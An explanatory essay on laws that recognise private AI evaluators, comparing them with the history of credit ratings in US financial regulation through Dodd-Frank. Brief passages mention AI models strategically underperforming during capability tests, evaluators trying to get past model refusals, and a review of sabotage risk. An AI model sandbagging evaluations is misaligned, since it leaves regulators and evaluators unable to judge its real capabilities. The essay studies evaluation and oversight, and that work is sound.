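# Statutory recognition of third-party AI evaluators and the risk that they replace oversight

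## How the law comes to depend on private evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests or audits a product or its maker and is neither the maker nor the government. Credit rating agencies, hospital accreditors and product-testing laboratories are examples. Governments have often written such organisations into law, first by listing the ones they accept and later by attaching consequences to their verdicts. They are now doing the same for artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives a role in assessing some AI systems to notified bodies, organisations that member states designate to check products against EU law. In the United States, Connecticut, Illinois and California each passed a law on private assessors of AI in 2026, and members of Congress introduced a bill to license them federally.

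Recognition means any act by which the law gives an evaluator official status, whether by registering, designating, accrediting or licensing it. Regulatory reliance is a rule under which the evaluator's verdict decides, or helps decide, a legal consequence for someone else. A state can recognise an evaluator without relying on it.

### What an AI evaluation is

AI evaluation covers several kinds of work. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws or give a novice real help with a pathogen. In a safeguard test, the tester tries to get past the protections around a model, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. In an audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what its safety framework commits it to do. In these published frameworks, large developers name the dangerous capabilities they watch for, the thresholds at which they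 act and the protections they then apply.

A capability test gives stronger evidence when it finds a capability than when it doesn't. A tester who gets a model to write a working attack on a bank's software has shown that the model can do it, but one who fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or deeper access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also expect that more capable systems will be more likely to underperform strategically during tests.

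Much therefore depends on how much access the evaluator has. With "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, the tester can only send prompts and read replies, as a customer does. Deeper access can include the reasoning a model writes before it answers, the developer's internal documents and, at the deepest level, the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. An auditor of the company also needs governance records and interviews with staff. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that much of the evidence about harm is at the businesses that use a model, and that often nobody collects it. They quote the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", which a survey used for an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show.

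Even a well-run test supports only a narrow conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to specify, for each finding, the version tested, its permitted uses, its users, the tools connected to it and anything the evaluation left out. They would not apply the finding to a new version or a different setting. Their example is a model that one firm uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants; only the second use may need outside evaluation. Developers also change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Legal certificates tend to last a year or more, so they may remain valid after the findings behind them have become misleading.

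### Who tests frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both public bodies, have tested models before release. METR, a private non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues place this review among the first to reach the lowest of their four levels of audit assurance. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes two further groups of private evaluators: the large accountancy firms, which have begun to sell AI audits, and small new firms that often specialise in one technical question or one law.

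Few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, many of them work for the developers or for evaluators the developers hire. Developers and evaluators often move in the same social circles and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. If a law requires both expertise and independence from the industry, few organisations may qualify.

Developers control evaluators' access to their models. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access available to the public, a few had early or privileged access, and confidential contracts usually set the terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that government institutes could likewise take part in joint testing without controlling it. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and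 phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running the models. By the paper's definition, an independent evaluator must be able to reach and publish its own judgement, run and repeat its own tests, and sustain its work over time. Few private evaluators of frontier models can count on meeting these conditions while a developer can end their access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings soon followed.

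### Why governments use private evaluators

The usual reasons for relying on private evaluators are scarce expertise, speed and cost. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand frontier models, and to keep pace with new designs. They propose that private auditors do the work while public authorities set minimum standards of independence and competence, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. Several co-authors work at organisations that carry out assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal. They also report evidence that governments can do some of this work themselves, since the British and American institutes found safety problems before release and the developers fixed them. A government that licenses evaluators also still needs its own experts to judge which evaluators are good.

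Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, leads with the argument that rules fixed in a statute go out of date, while competing evaluators can keep improving their methods. This seems right about statutes, but it is a weaker argument against a public agency that can revise its own test methods. Competition also allows evaluator shopping, in which a developer picks the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

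Private evaluation lets the industry pay instead of the taxpayer, but the industry can also pay for reviews by a government agency. Kalkar and colleagues point to US drug companies, which since 1992 have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. The agency itself still decides whether a drug is safe.

### One developer on the way up

Suppose Larkfield, an invented developer large enough to fall under every law mentioned below, hires Pell, an invented evaluator. If the law doesn't recognize evaluators, Larkfield chooses and pays Pell, and the two negotiate what Pell may test and publish. A bad result has consequences only if Larkfield's managers, its customers or the press act on it.

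Registration changes this least. California's new registration law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. Pell must pay a fee, avoid financial ties that would impair its objectivity, and accept that the public can report it for misconduct. Larkfield must then choose from a public list when it buys that kind of audit, but Pell's place on the list doesn't mean the state has found it competent.

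Designation adds that finding. California's companion law, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Recent US laws and bills use this name for private bodies that government approves to assess AI. Pell applies with its qualifications, benchmarks and methods. Larkfield has no duty to hire an IVO, and the law disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system. The effect on Larkfield is commercial, because a hospital or bank shopping for a model will probably give more weight to a report from a designated body. Langenbucher expects demand for such audits to come usually from market expectations, more than from legal compulsion.

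Pell cannot do the reserved work without a licence. The clearest model of licensing is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official could license Pell only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to keep the models it assesses at an acceptable level of risk. The government would then have approved Pell's method as well as its credentials, and the official would bear some of the blame if the method failed.

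Next the law can require Larkfield to use an evaluator. From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to retain an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's AI safety act, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini. Larkfield can then no longer refuse an audit or withhold the relevant files, although it still hires the auditor. Laws need not take these steps in order. Illinois requires an audit by a competent auditor but does not license auditors, while California designates auditors but does not require anyone to hire them.

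The last step is to give the verdict legal effect, and the effect can be weak or strong.

The law relies least on an evaluator's verdict when it treats the verdict only as evidence. If someone sues Larkfield over harm from its model, SB 813 makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Connecticut's pilot scheme is narrower. According to OLR (2026), the state legislature's research office, a verification counts as evidence only in private suits over injury or property damage, only for harms within the verifier's approved scope, and never in an enforcement action by the state.

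A safe harbour goes further and protects Larkfield from some or all liability because it passed. *California Senate Bill SB813*, from the bill tracker LegiPlex, describes an earlier version of SB 813 that might have shielded developers in civil suits over certified models. The version that became law has only the evidence rule.

Under deemed compliance, a regulator treats Larkfield as having met a legal requirement because Pell has passed it, and sends no inspector of its own. If the law also requires Pell's approval before sale, Larkfield cannot sell the model without it. European law already gives notified bodies that power over many medical devices. A slow or mistaken evaluator then makes Larkfield miss its release date, and a lenient one lets Larkfield sell the model legally.

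### Two kinds of withdrawal

A government that regrets the arrangement can withdraw either recognition or reliance. Withdrawing recognition takes away one evaluator's status but leaves the rules in place, so if Pell loses its licence, Larkfield must find another licensed body. Withdrawing reliance removes evaluators' verdicts from the rules altogether. Larkfield may still hire Pell, but the verdict no longer has legal effect, and the state must judge for itself, find another measure or drop the requirement.

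The new AI laws cover withdrawal of recognition in some detail. SB 813 requires the agency to consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to end a designation. Connecticut's commissioner may revoke approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation in several situations, including when technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete.

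These powers depend on a supply of replacement evaluators. Connecticut may approve at most five verifiers, and if it has approved only two, revoking one's approval leaves a monopoly. A revocation also casts doubt on all the evaluator's earlier verdicts, which developers may have relied on for products and contracts.

Planning how to stop relying on evaluators' verdicts is harder, because by then other rules and private contracts may refer to them too. Connecticut partly addresses this by ending its pilot on 31 March 2031. An official evaluation must come out more than two years earlier, so the legislature will have to decide on the evidence whether to continue the pilot.

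### Informing a decision and replacing it

An evaluator's verdict informs an official's decision if the official can read it, disagree and act on the disagreement, but replaces the decision if the legal consequence follows from the verdict alone. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act leaves the decision with an official. According to Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary must then make a finding before restricting the model, and must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. A rule that barred any model without a certificate would replace the official's decision with the evaluator's verdict.

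Officials can come to depend on a private evaluator even when the wording of a rule doesn't require it. An official with no staff able to repeat a test will nearly always agree with the tester. Similarly, the Secretary could act without a referral, but if the verifier reports no danger and the department has nobody else checking, the absence of a referral becomes a clearance in practice. European financial law addresses habitual reliance as well as reliance written into rules. After the 2008 crisis, Langenbucher notes, the EU required its institutions and member states to avoid rules that trigger "sole or mechanistic reliance" on credit ratings.

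### Three risks and their signs

The law depends on private evaluators when a rule, or the authority that enforces it, cannot work without their verdicts. An authority depends on them if the rule provides no other way to reach the same legal result should they close. Another sign of dependence is that the authority has grounds to strike off an evaluator but keeps postponing it. American financial regulators began writing credit ratings into their rules in 1936, and by 2008 many of their rules had no ready substitute for the ratings.

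A conflict of interest exists when the evaluator stands to gain from a particular verdict. The risk depends on who chooses the evaluator, who pays it and how much of its income comes from one client. The standard defence is that an evaluator with many clients would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could earn from one false verdict. Langenbucher identifies conditions under which this defence fails, such as when one client provides most of the evaluator's fees or when outsiders cannot tell afterwards that the evaluator failed. Both conditions seem likely in frontier AI, which has few developers and hardly any public record against which to check a verdict. SB 813 bars payment that depends on the result but allows the assessed company to pay the evaluator at market rates, so an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company.

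Displaced oversight is the loss of a public authority's own judgement, staff or powers because an evaluator's verdict has taken their place. Its signs in budgets and files are fewer inspectors after recognition than before, decisions that cite only the evaluator's report, and years in which no official departs from the verdict. It can happen even when the evaluator is honest, so rules on conflicts of interest do not prevent it.

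There is little public oversight of AI to displace yet, so the more likely loss is that governments never build the capacity for it. Even sympathetic designs leave room for this. Kalkar and colleagues would bar the body that designates evaluators from running evaluations, to avoid a conflict of interest. The body would instead re-examine a sample of the evaluators' work, some chosen at random and some because the stakes are high. This sampling is a real check only if the body employs people who could have done the evaluations themselves.

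## Credit ratings in United States financial rules, 1936 to 2008

A credit rating is a private firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. John Moody began publishing letter ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, and his firm, Moody's, still dominates the business with Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. AAA marks the safest debt. Debt rated BBB or better (Baa on Moody's scale) is "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Ratings began as advice that investors were free to ignore. From 1936 to 2008, American regulators gave ratings more and more legal consequences but did little to check whether they were accurate.

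### The bank rule of 1936

The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, first used ratings in 1931, when he let banks avoid writing down bonds rated BBB or better. The rule of 1936 also limited what banks could buy, banning securities that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". A footnote, reproduced in an article for the Cato Institute, tied this ban to ratings. Banks could find the meaning of these terms in "recognized rating manuals", and a doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals.

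The Comptroller didn't name the manuals or explain what qualified a manual as recognised. The firms that published them were small, and by one later account Moody's had no more than four staff at any time between 1920 and 1935. Melchior Palyi objected in 1938 that 70% of the railroad bonds that defaulted in 1924 had carried investment-grade ratings from Moody's. He wrote that using ratings "merely shifts the burden of the problem" from the regulator to the unknown philosophy of the agencies. Few large American companies defaulted in the decades after the Second World War, so banks lost little from the weakness Palyi described.

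### How the SEC came to recognise three firms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) turned to ratings while trying to stop the failure of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Many had collapsed between 1968 and 1970, endangering their customers' savings. The SEC already capped a broker-dealer's debts at a multiple of its net capital. To calculate net capital, a firm deducts a percentage of the value of each security it owns, known as a haircut, in case the price falls before it can sell. The SEC had set the haircuts itself for thirty years, but it exempted members of the large stock exchanges, and the New York Stock Exchange told its members to use ratings.

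Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, used the SEC's archived letters and memoranda to trace how this rule was rewritten. The draft of December 1972 did not mention ratings. Firms close to the New York exchange suggested using them during the public consultation. Only 13 of the 151 letters referred to ratings, and nine of those recommended making them mandatory. Some SEC staff preferred to rely on a bond's current market price. They had good reason to distrust the agencies, because the SEC's investigation of Penn Central had found that the railroad's short-term debt kept a "prime" rating until three weeks before its bankruptcy in 1970. Lee Pickard, the official most involved in the rule, told reporters in September 1973 that relying on ratings "would take us away from our traditional concept of never commenting on a security".

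The SEC proposed it anyway that November. Under the final rule of June 1975, a bond received a smaller haircut if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs, rated it investment grade. The SEC probably used the label to keep out bogus raters, since a broker-dealer could otherwise have paid a new firm to call its bonds safe. But it published no definition of the term and no list of firms that qualified. A Chicago broker-dealer had asked the SEC to name the firms and suggested S&P, Moody's and Fitch. SEC staff later confirmed those three in letters replying to individual companies.

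Within months, in the autumn of 1975, New York City fell into a fiscal crisis. Moody's and S&P had kept high ratings on its debt until shortly before. When members of Congress proposed letting cities appeal to the SEC against a downgrade, Commissioner Philip Loomis replied that the agency did not wish to judge the opinions in ratings. SEC staff concluded in 1977 that both firms had failed to make diligent inquiry into the city's finances, but did not propose reviewing either firm's status or the rule. A review could probably have done little. The rule called for two ratings and the SEC had recognised three firms, so suspending the two at fault would have left it unworkable.

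### The label spreads and the list stays short

Other lawmakers soon adopted the NRSRO label. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) describes its use in securities, banking and education law, some state insurance codes and a statute in El Salvador. In 1984 Congress defined a "mortgage related security" as one that, among other things, had one of the two highest ratings from an NRSRO.

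The rules did not all give ratings the same weight. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and many savers treat them almost as cash. The SEC limited these funds to securities in the top two short-term rating categories, or unrated ones of similar quality, and allowed no more than 5% of a fund's assets in the lower of the two. The fund's adviser also had to find independently that each security carried minimal credit risk, so a high rating alone was not enough. But for a broker-dealer's bonds, the rating determined the haircut. The economist Lawrence White told a Senate committee that this kind of reliance on ratings had given private judgements "the force of law".

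SEC staff recognised rating firms through "no-action letters", in which they promised not to recommend enforcement against broker-dealers who used a given firm's ratings. They recognised four more firms this way: Duff and Phelps in 1982, McCarthy Crisanti & Maffei in 1983, IBCA in 1990 and Thomson BankWatch in 1991. All four merged with or were bought by other recognised firms, and by the end of 2000 only the original three remained. The staff's most important test was whether the main users of ratings in the United States already regarded a firm as credible. This test was nearly circular, because many investors had little use for a rating that the rules did not count.

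The SEC knew the system was unsatisfactory. In 1994 it asked the public whether to keep the label, and most of the 25 respondents wanted to keep it and opposed closer supervision of the agencies. In 1997 the SEC proposed a rule setting out the criteria for the label, but never adopted it. The agencies rated Enron, an energy company, a good credit risk until four days before its bankruptcy in 2001. At a 2003 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a member complained that the SEC had studied the subject for more than a decade without reaching a firm conclusion.

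Under the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, the SEC recognized rating agencies through registration instead of no-action letters and gained the power to examine them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), registered agencies also had to disclose their past performance, procedures and conflicts of interest. But the act barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them, and it left in place the financial rules that relied on ratings. The SEC issued its implementing rules in June 2007, a month before the agencies began downgrading mortgage securities in large numbers.

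### What a rating was worth to a bank

Capital is roughly the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Under the rules of the early 2000s, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The weights reflected how risky regulators thought each class of asset was. Ordinary business loans had a weight of 100%, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. Well-secured home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so the same amount required $4 million.

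Late in 2001, federal bank regulators tied the risk weights for securitisations to credit ratings. In a securitisation, a bank sells loans to a trust, which pays for them by issuing securities in layers, called tranches. Losses fall on the bottom tranche first and the top tranche last.

| Tranche | Amount | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated AAA or AA | $94 million | 20% | $1.504 million |
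| Rated A | $3 million | 50% | $0.120 million |
| Rated BBB | $2 million | 100% | $0.160 million |
| Unrated, takes first losses | $1 million | Dollar for dollar | $1.000 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $2.784 million |

The bank owns the same mortgages as before and would lose the same amount if the borrowers stopped paying, but its required capital has fallen from $4 million to about $2.8 million. If it sells the bottom tranche, the requirement drops to about $1.8 million. That sale removes some real risk, but how much capital the bank should still hold depends on whether the top tranche deserves its rating.

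Suppose the top tranche really deserved a BBB. Its capital requirement would have been $7.52 million instead of $1.504 million, so the generous rating saves the bank about $6 million in capital. If capital costs the bank ten percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the saving is worth about $600,000 a year. The bank could accept an interest rate roughly 0.64 points lower on the tranche and be no worse off, so it has no reason to complain that the rating is too high, at least until it takes losses on the tranche.

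A bank also needed little capital against a security insured by an AAA-rated company, because it could rely on the insurer's rating, as Soroushian (2016) explains in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*. The insurer American International Group (AIG) reported in 2007 that it had sold $379 billion of credit protection to financial institutions to give them "regulatory capital relief rather than risk mitigation".

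### The regulatory licence

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued that the value of credit ratings as information had fallen sharply since the mid-1970s, because the agencies often downgraded borrowers only after the bad news was public. Yet the agencies had become richer and more influential. This puzzled Partnoy, because if their business had depended on reputation, as the standard defence of private evaluators assumes, they should have been in decline.

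Partnoy argued that the rating agencies were selling something besides information. He called the rating a "regulatory licence" because a private firm was in effect selling permission that the law had created. A rule gives the holder of a bond some benefit if the bond's rating is high enough, such as a smaller haircut, a lower capital charge or permission to buy the bond at all. Investors will pay more for a bond that brings the benefit, so the borrower can pay a lower interest rate, and it will pay for the rating up to roughly the amount it saves. Only a recognised agency can supply a rating that counts, which keeps the number of sellers small and the fees high. The benefit depends only on the letter grade, so a AAA based on careless analysis lowers a bank's capital charge by exactly as much as one based on careful analysis.

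Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, agreed with much of this. He warned the SEC in 1995 that rating fees were coming to buy "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government". The complaint was odd because Moody's benefited from the arrangement. Partnoy suspected that Moody's expected to do well without protection and feared further regulation.

The theory can hold even if ratings carry real information, though Partnoy often comes close to calling them worthless. If they are informative, the question is how much the licence weakens the agencies' incentive to get them right. Some scholars think the licence matters little. The economic historian Richard Sylla considers the SEC's designation of particular firms a minor detail in the industry's history, and others defend the agencies by pointing out that ratings correlate with defaults. Partnoy replies that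 anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce ratings that correlate with defaults.

### Who paid, and who chose

Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Both changes came before the 1975 rule, which counts against the Cato Institute article's claim that the agencies switched to issuer payment to profit from their official status. Photocopiers are a likelier cause, since they let one subscriber copy a manual for many others.

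Issuer payment adds to the effect of the licence because the borrowers who pay for ratings benefit from high grades. When investors paid, an agency that rated borrowers too generously risked annoying subscribers who had bought its manual to avoid losses. Charging investors doesn't fully solve the problem, however, because a subscribing bank that wants a low capital requirement also prefers generous ratings.

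The bank arranging a securitisation could shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and hiring those that offered the best grades, so an agency that tightened its standards could lose the deal. The bank could also redraw the tranches until the top one just qualified for the desired grade. An ordinary company cannot easily rearrange its business to suit a rating model. According to a press report cited by the Congressional Research Service, rating securities built from pools of loans, known as structured finance, brought in 53% of Moody's revenue by the first quarter of 2007.

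### Evidence that ratings became too generous

*Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) provides the most direct test of the 1975 rule. It compares US corporate bonds that already had Moody's ratings at the end of May 1975 with bonds that Moody's rated between July 1975 and the end of 1978, and counts defaults until the end of 1987. If ratings had kept the same meaning, bonds with the same rating should have defaulted about equally often in both groups. Before adjusting for rating level, the later group's default rate was 4.28 percentage points higher than the earlier group's 2.18%. The gap was somewhat smaller, but remained, among bonds with the same rating. Bonds that began at Baa, the lowest investment grade, were 19.5 percentage points more likely to fall to junk if Moody's had rated them after the rule. The licence theory predicts the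 most inflation at this boundary because many regulatory benefits stop there.

The study covers one agency and one date, and the rule introduced recognition and reliance together, so their effects cannot be separated. The earlier bonds had already been on the market for some time, while the later ones were new, and new borrowers may be riskier in ways that a rating misses. Behr and colleagues treat the rule as largely unexpected, but Smith and Wright show that the SEC had published its proposal in November 1973. If Moody's had already begun to relax its standards by May 1975, the study would understate the effect. Ratings also still ranked bonds by risk after the rule, when a Baa bond was 3.6 times as likely to default as an A bond. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that ratings had lost nearly all their value as information. A more modest reading is that ratings rose across the whole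 scale.

Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan tested whether market prices reflect the regulatory benefits of a rating. SEC staff recognised DBRS, a Canadian agency, in February 2003, and its ratings presumably held no more information afterwards than before. Where DBRS rated a company above the other agencies, the company's borrowing cost then fell by about 0.39 percentage points for each step of difference. The fall occurred where the better rating eased a regulatory requirement. This is good evidence that investors pay for a rating's legal effect, but it doesn't show that DBRS lowered its standards.

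The best evidence that issuer payment raises ratings comes from S&P, which switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After the change, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, and they rose for the bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy can't easily explain the result.

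Behr and colleagues cite a study by Valentina Bruno and others, which found that the ratings of Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, did not decline in quality after the SEC recognised it. Egan-Jones is a single small agency, so the finding isn't conclusive, but it suggests that recognition does most harm when issuers pay for the ratings.

### How much of the failure was due to recognition

The agencies began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007, and some securities quickly fell from high investment grade to junk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 ultimately lost that rating. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) quotes the commission's verdict that the agencies were "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

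Corporate ratings held up much better in the same years, although the same three agencies issued them under the same federal recognition and the borrowers paid for them. So neither recognition nor issuer payment alone can explain the collapse, and something about mortgage securities must also have contributed.

Ignorance was part of the reason the ratings failed. The agencies had long experience of companies failing in good years and bad, but their mortgage models did not use data from periods when house prices fell. If prices fall nationwide, borrowers default together, and losses reach tranches that looked safe when defaults seemed mostly independent. Mortgage fraud and careless lending made the data worse. Defenders of the agencies say that many respected observers also expected house prices to keep rising. This defence has some force, and the fall in prices surely explains why so many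 ratings failed at once.

Adam Ashcraft, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and James Vickery found that rating standards for securities backed by subprime and other non-traditional mortgages declined between early 2005 and mid-2007. John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built largely from other securities, often the lower tranches of mortgage deals. They found that a leading agency had frequently made the AAA portion larger than its own main model supported, and that the deals with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. A bad model cannot fully explain why ratings were too high if the agency was departing from that model in the issuer's favour.

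The best evidence against the rules themselves comes from commercial mortgages, which are loans on offices, shops and similar buildings. In 2002 regulators cut the capital that banks needed against highly rated commercial mortgage securities, but not against residential ones, which therefore serve as a rough control. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found that the prices of highly rated commercial securities then rose relative to similar corporate bonds, while the prices of lower-rated ones did not. The agencies also upgraded commercial securities much faster than comparable residential ones, as Partnoy's theory predicts. But residential securities later failed on a huge scale without a matching capital cut, which suggests that ratings could become inflated without one.

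No study divides the blame into percentages. On this evidence, bad models and falling house prices account for most of the downgrades, while issuers paying for ratings and shopping among agencies accounts for much of the decline in standards from 2005. Recognition seems to have had a smaller direct effect on the quality of ratings, perhaps about the size Behr and colleagues found in corporate bonds. It had a larger effect on who suffered from the mistakes. The rules encouraged banks to hold securities whose safety rested on the ratings, and let them set aside very little capital in case the ratings were wrong. When AIG's own rating fell, the protection it had sold became doubtful at the same time as the securities it covered.

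Partnoy had proposed in 1999 that regulators remove ratings from their rules and instead use credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for holding a riskier bond. That might not have saved the banks, because spreads on AAA mortgage securities were also narrow in 2006, and a rule based on them would have required little capital. But the capital rules were themselves helping to narrow those spreads, which might have been wider under Partnoy's proposal. Congress adopted the first half of his proposal in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and left each to find a substitute.

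## The removal of credit ratings from bank and securities rules after 2010

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act gave each federal agency a year to review its rules that required an assessment of creditworthiness. The agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute a standard it considered appropriate. The section takes up 24 lines of the 848-page act, according to HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule*. Republican congressmen Scott Garrett and Spencer Bachus proposed the idea, and Democrat Barney Frank, one of the act's namesakes, helped draft it. Garrett later said that investors had stopped doing their own checking because the government required ratings. The Federal Reserve alone had 46 references to remove, according to GlobalCapital's *Fed Needs To Remove 46 Credit-Rating Rule References*.

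The section ended regulators' reliance on credit ratings but not their recognition of rating agencies. The SEC continued to register the agencies, and other parts of the act gave it a dedicated office to supervise them and the power to revoke their registration. State laws, private contracts and pension funds' investment policies could still use ratings. The section made no exceptions, although the SEC had just decided that it needed some. Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self Reliance*, recounts that in 2009 the SEC kept most of the ratings in its money market fund rule, and that its own inspectors could not see what else would keep the funds in the safest securities.

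### Definitions in place of grades

Most agencies replaced ratings with a definition. Under the definition the Comptroller of the Currency issued in June 2012, a security is investment grade if the issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments", meaning that the risk of default is low and the bank can expect full and timely repayment. This wording is close to S&P's description of a BBB borrower. A bank must reach the finding itself, and its supervisors can reject it. The bank may cite ratings if it can justify using them. The Comptroller's 1936 rule also began with a verbal standard, but it referred banks to the rating manuals for its meaning.

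Banks now have to do credit analysis or buy it, and supervisors have to check it. Mollengarden complains that the definition is nearly circular, since a bank shows that a borrower can repay by showing that the borrower can repay. A bank that owns a doubtful bond also has an obvious reason to judge that the issuer can repay.

A definition is also too coarse to set capital requirements. The earlier international rules, known as Basel II, sorted corporate bonds into four classes of risk, but according to Soroushian, the American rules written after Dodd-Frank have only one. A bank therefore needs as much capital to hold the safest company's bonds as it does to hold a riskier company's, which pay more interest. David Wilson, the Comptroller's chief national bank examiner, told Congress in 2011 that it was hard to write definitions as finely graded as the old classes.

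Some regulators did very little. The credit union regulator replaced "reports of nationally-recognized statistical rating organizations" with "external assessments of creditworthiness", which covers the same reports. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation still had a rule in 2017 that named the rating agencies' top two short-term grades. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had allowed a foreign bank to hold customers' money if it had either $1 billion of capital or a high rating, and it deleted the rating option. Mollengarden doubts that deletion alone complied with the act, which called for a substitute. Deleting the option still seems to be one of the better policies, because anyone can check a bank's capital, though it excludes small banks that are sound.

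### A formula for securitisations

Bank regulators wrote a formula for securitisations, where ratings had failed worst. It starts with the capital a bank would need if it owned the underlying loans directly, which is 4% for the well-secured mortgages in the earlier example. The bank then adjusts this figure for troubled loans, chiefly those at least 90 days behind. If W is the share of such loans, the result is (1 − W) × 4% + W × 50%. A tranche that would absorb losses up to that level needs a dollar of capital for every dollar held. Above that level the charge falls exponentially, at a rate set by a parameter called p, which is 0.5 for ordinary securitisations and higher for those built out of other securitisations. The risk weight cannot go below 20%.

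The table applies the formula to the $100 million pool, assuming an outside bank buys all four tranches and every borrower is paying on time.

| Tranche | Amount | Capital under the 2001 ratings rule | Capital under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated AAA or AA | $94 million | $1.504 million | $1.504 million |
| Rated A | $3 million | $0.120 million | $2.264 million |
| Rated BBB | $2 million | $0.160 million | $2.000 million |
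| Unrated, takes first losses | $1 million | $1.000 million | $1.000 million |
| Total | $100 million | $2.784 million | $6.768 million |

The lower tranches no longer offer a capital saving, even with a good agency rating. The top tranche still has the 20% risk weight that came with an AAA rating, because the formula alone would give about 10% and the rules set a floor of 20%. A bank can therefore still hold very little capital against the kind of security the old rules encouraged it to buy, as long as the borrowers keep paying.

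If 4% of the loans fall seriously behind, the top tranche's risk weight rises to about 37% and its capital to $2.76 million. Soroushian objects that this increase comes only after borrowers have missed payments, and suggests adding unemployment and house prices to the formula. If the formula had been in force while house prices were still rising, it would probably have given no warning about most top tranches. Banks can also design deals around a published formula, as they once did around the agencies' models, but they cannot shop for a more lenient version. A bank must apply the same method to all its securitisations, either this formula or a simpler one available to smaller banks.

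### Country risk classes

For loans to foreign governments and banks, the regulators turned to another outside evaluator, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its experts place countries in classes from 0 to 7 to set minimum premiums on export credits. Using the classes costs regulators almost nothing, and no borrower pays the OECD for a better one. However, the OECD warns that the classes do not measure the risk that a government will default and should not be compared with rating agencies' ratings of governments. Its rich members have no class, and the American rule gives an OECD member without one a risk weight of zero unless it has recently defaulted. The rule therefore treats Italian government bonds as no riskier than German ones, although the rating agencies place them many grades apart.

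### Money market funds and Regulation M

The SEC took more than four years to rewrite its money market fund rule. The old rule combined a ratings test with the fund's own finding that a security carried minimal credit risk. In March 2011 the SEC proposed that funds sort securities into two tiers themselves, without ratings. Fund managers replied that neither they nor the SEC would be able to tell the tiers apart. In 2014 the SEC proposed a single test of "exceptionally strong capacity" to pay, and cited the definitions of Fitch, Moody's and S&P to illustrate the phrase. Managers found that no clearer. The final rule, adopted in September 2015, kept only the finding of minimal credit risk and listed factors to consider, such as the issuer's finances and its ability to repay in a crisis.

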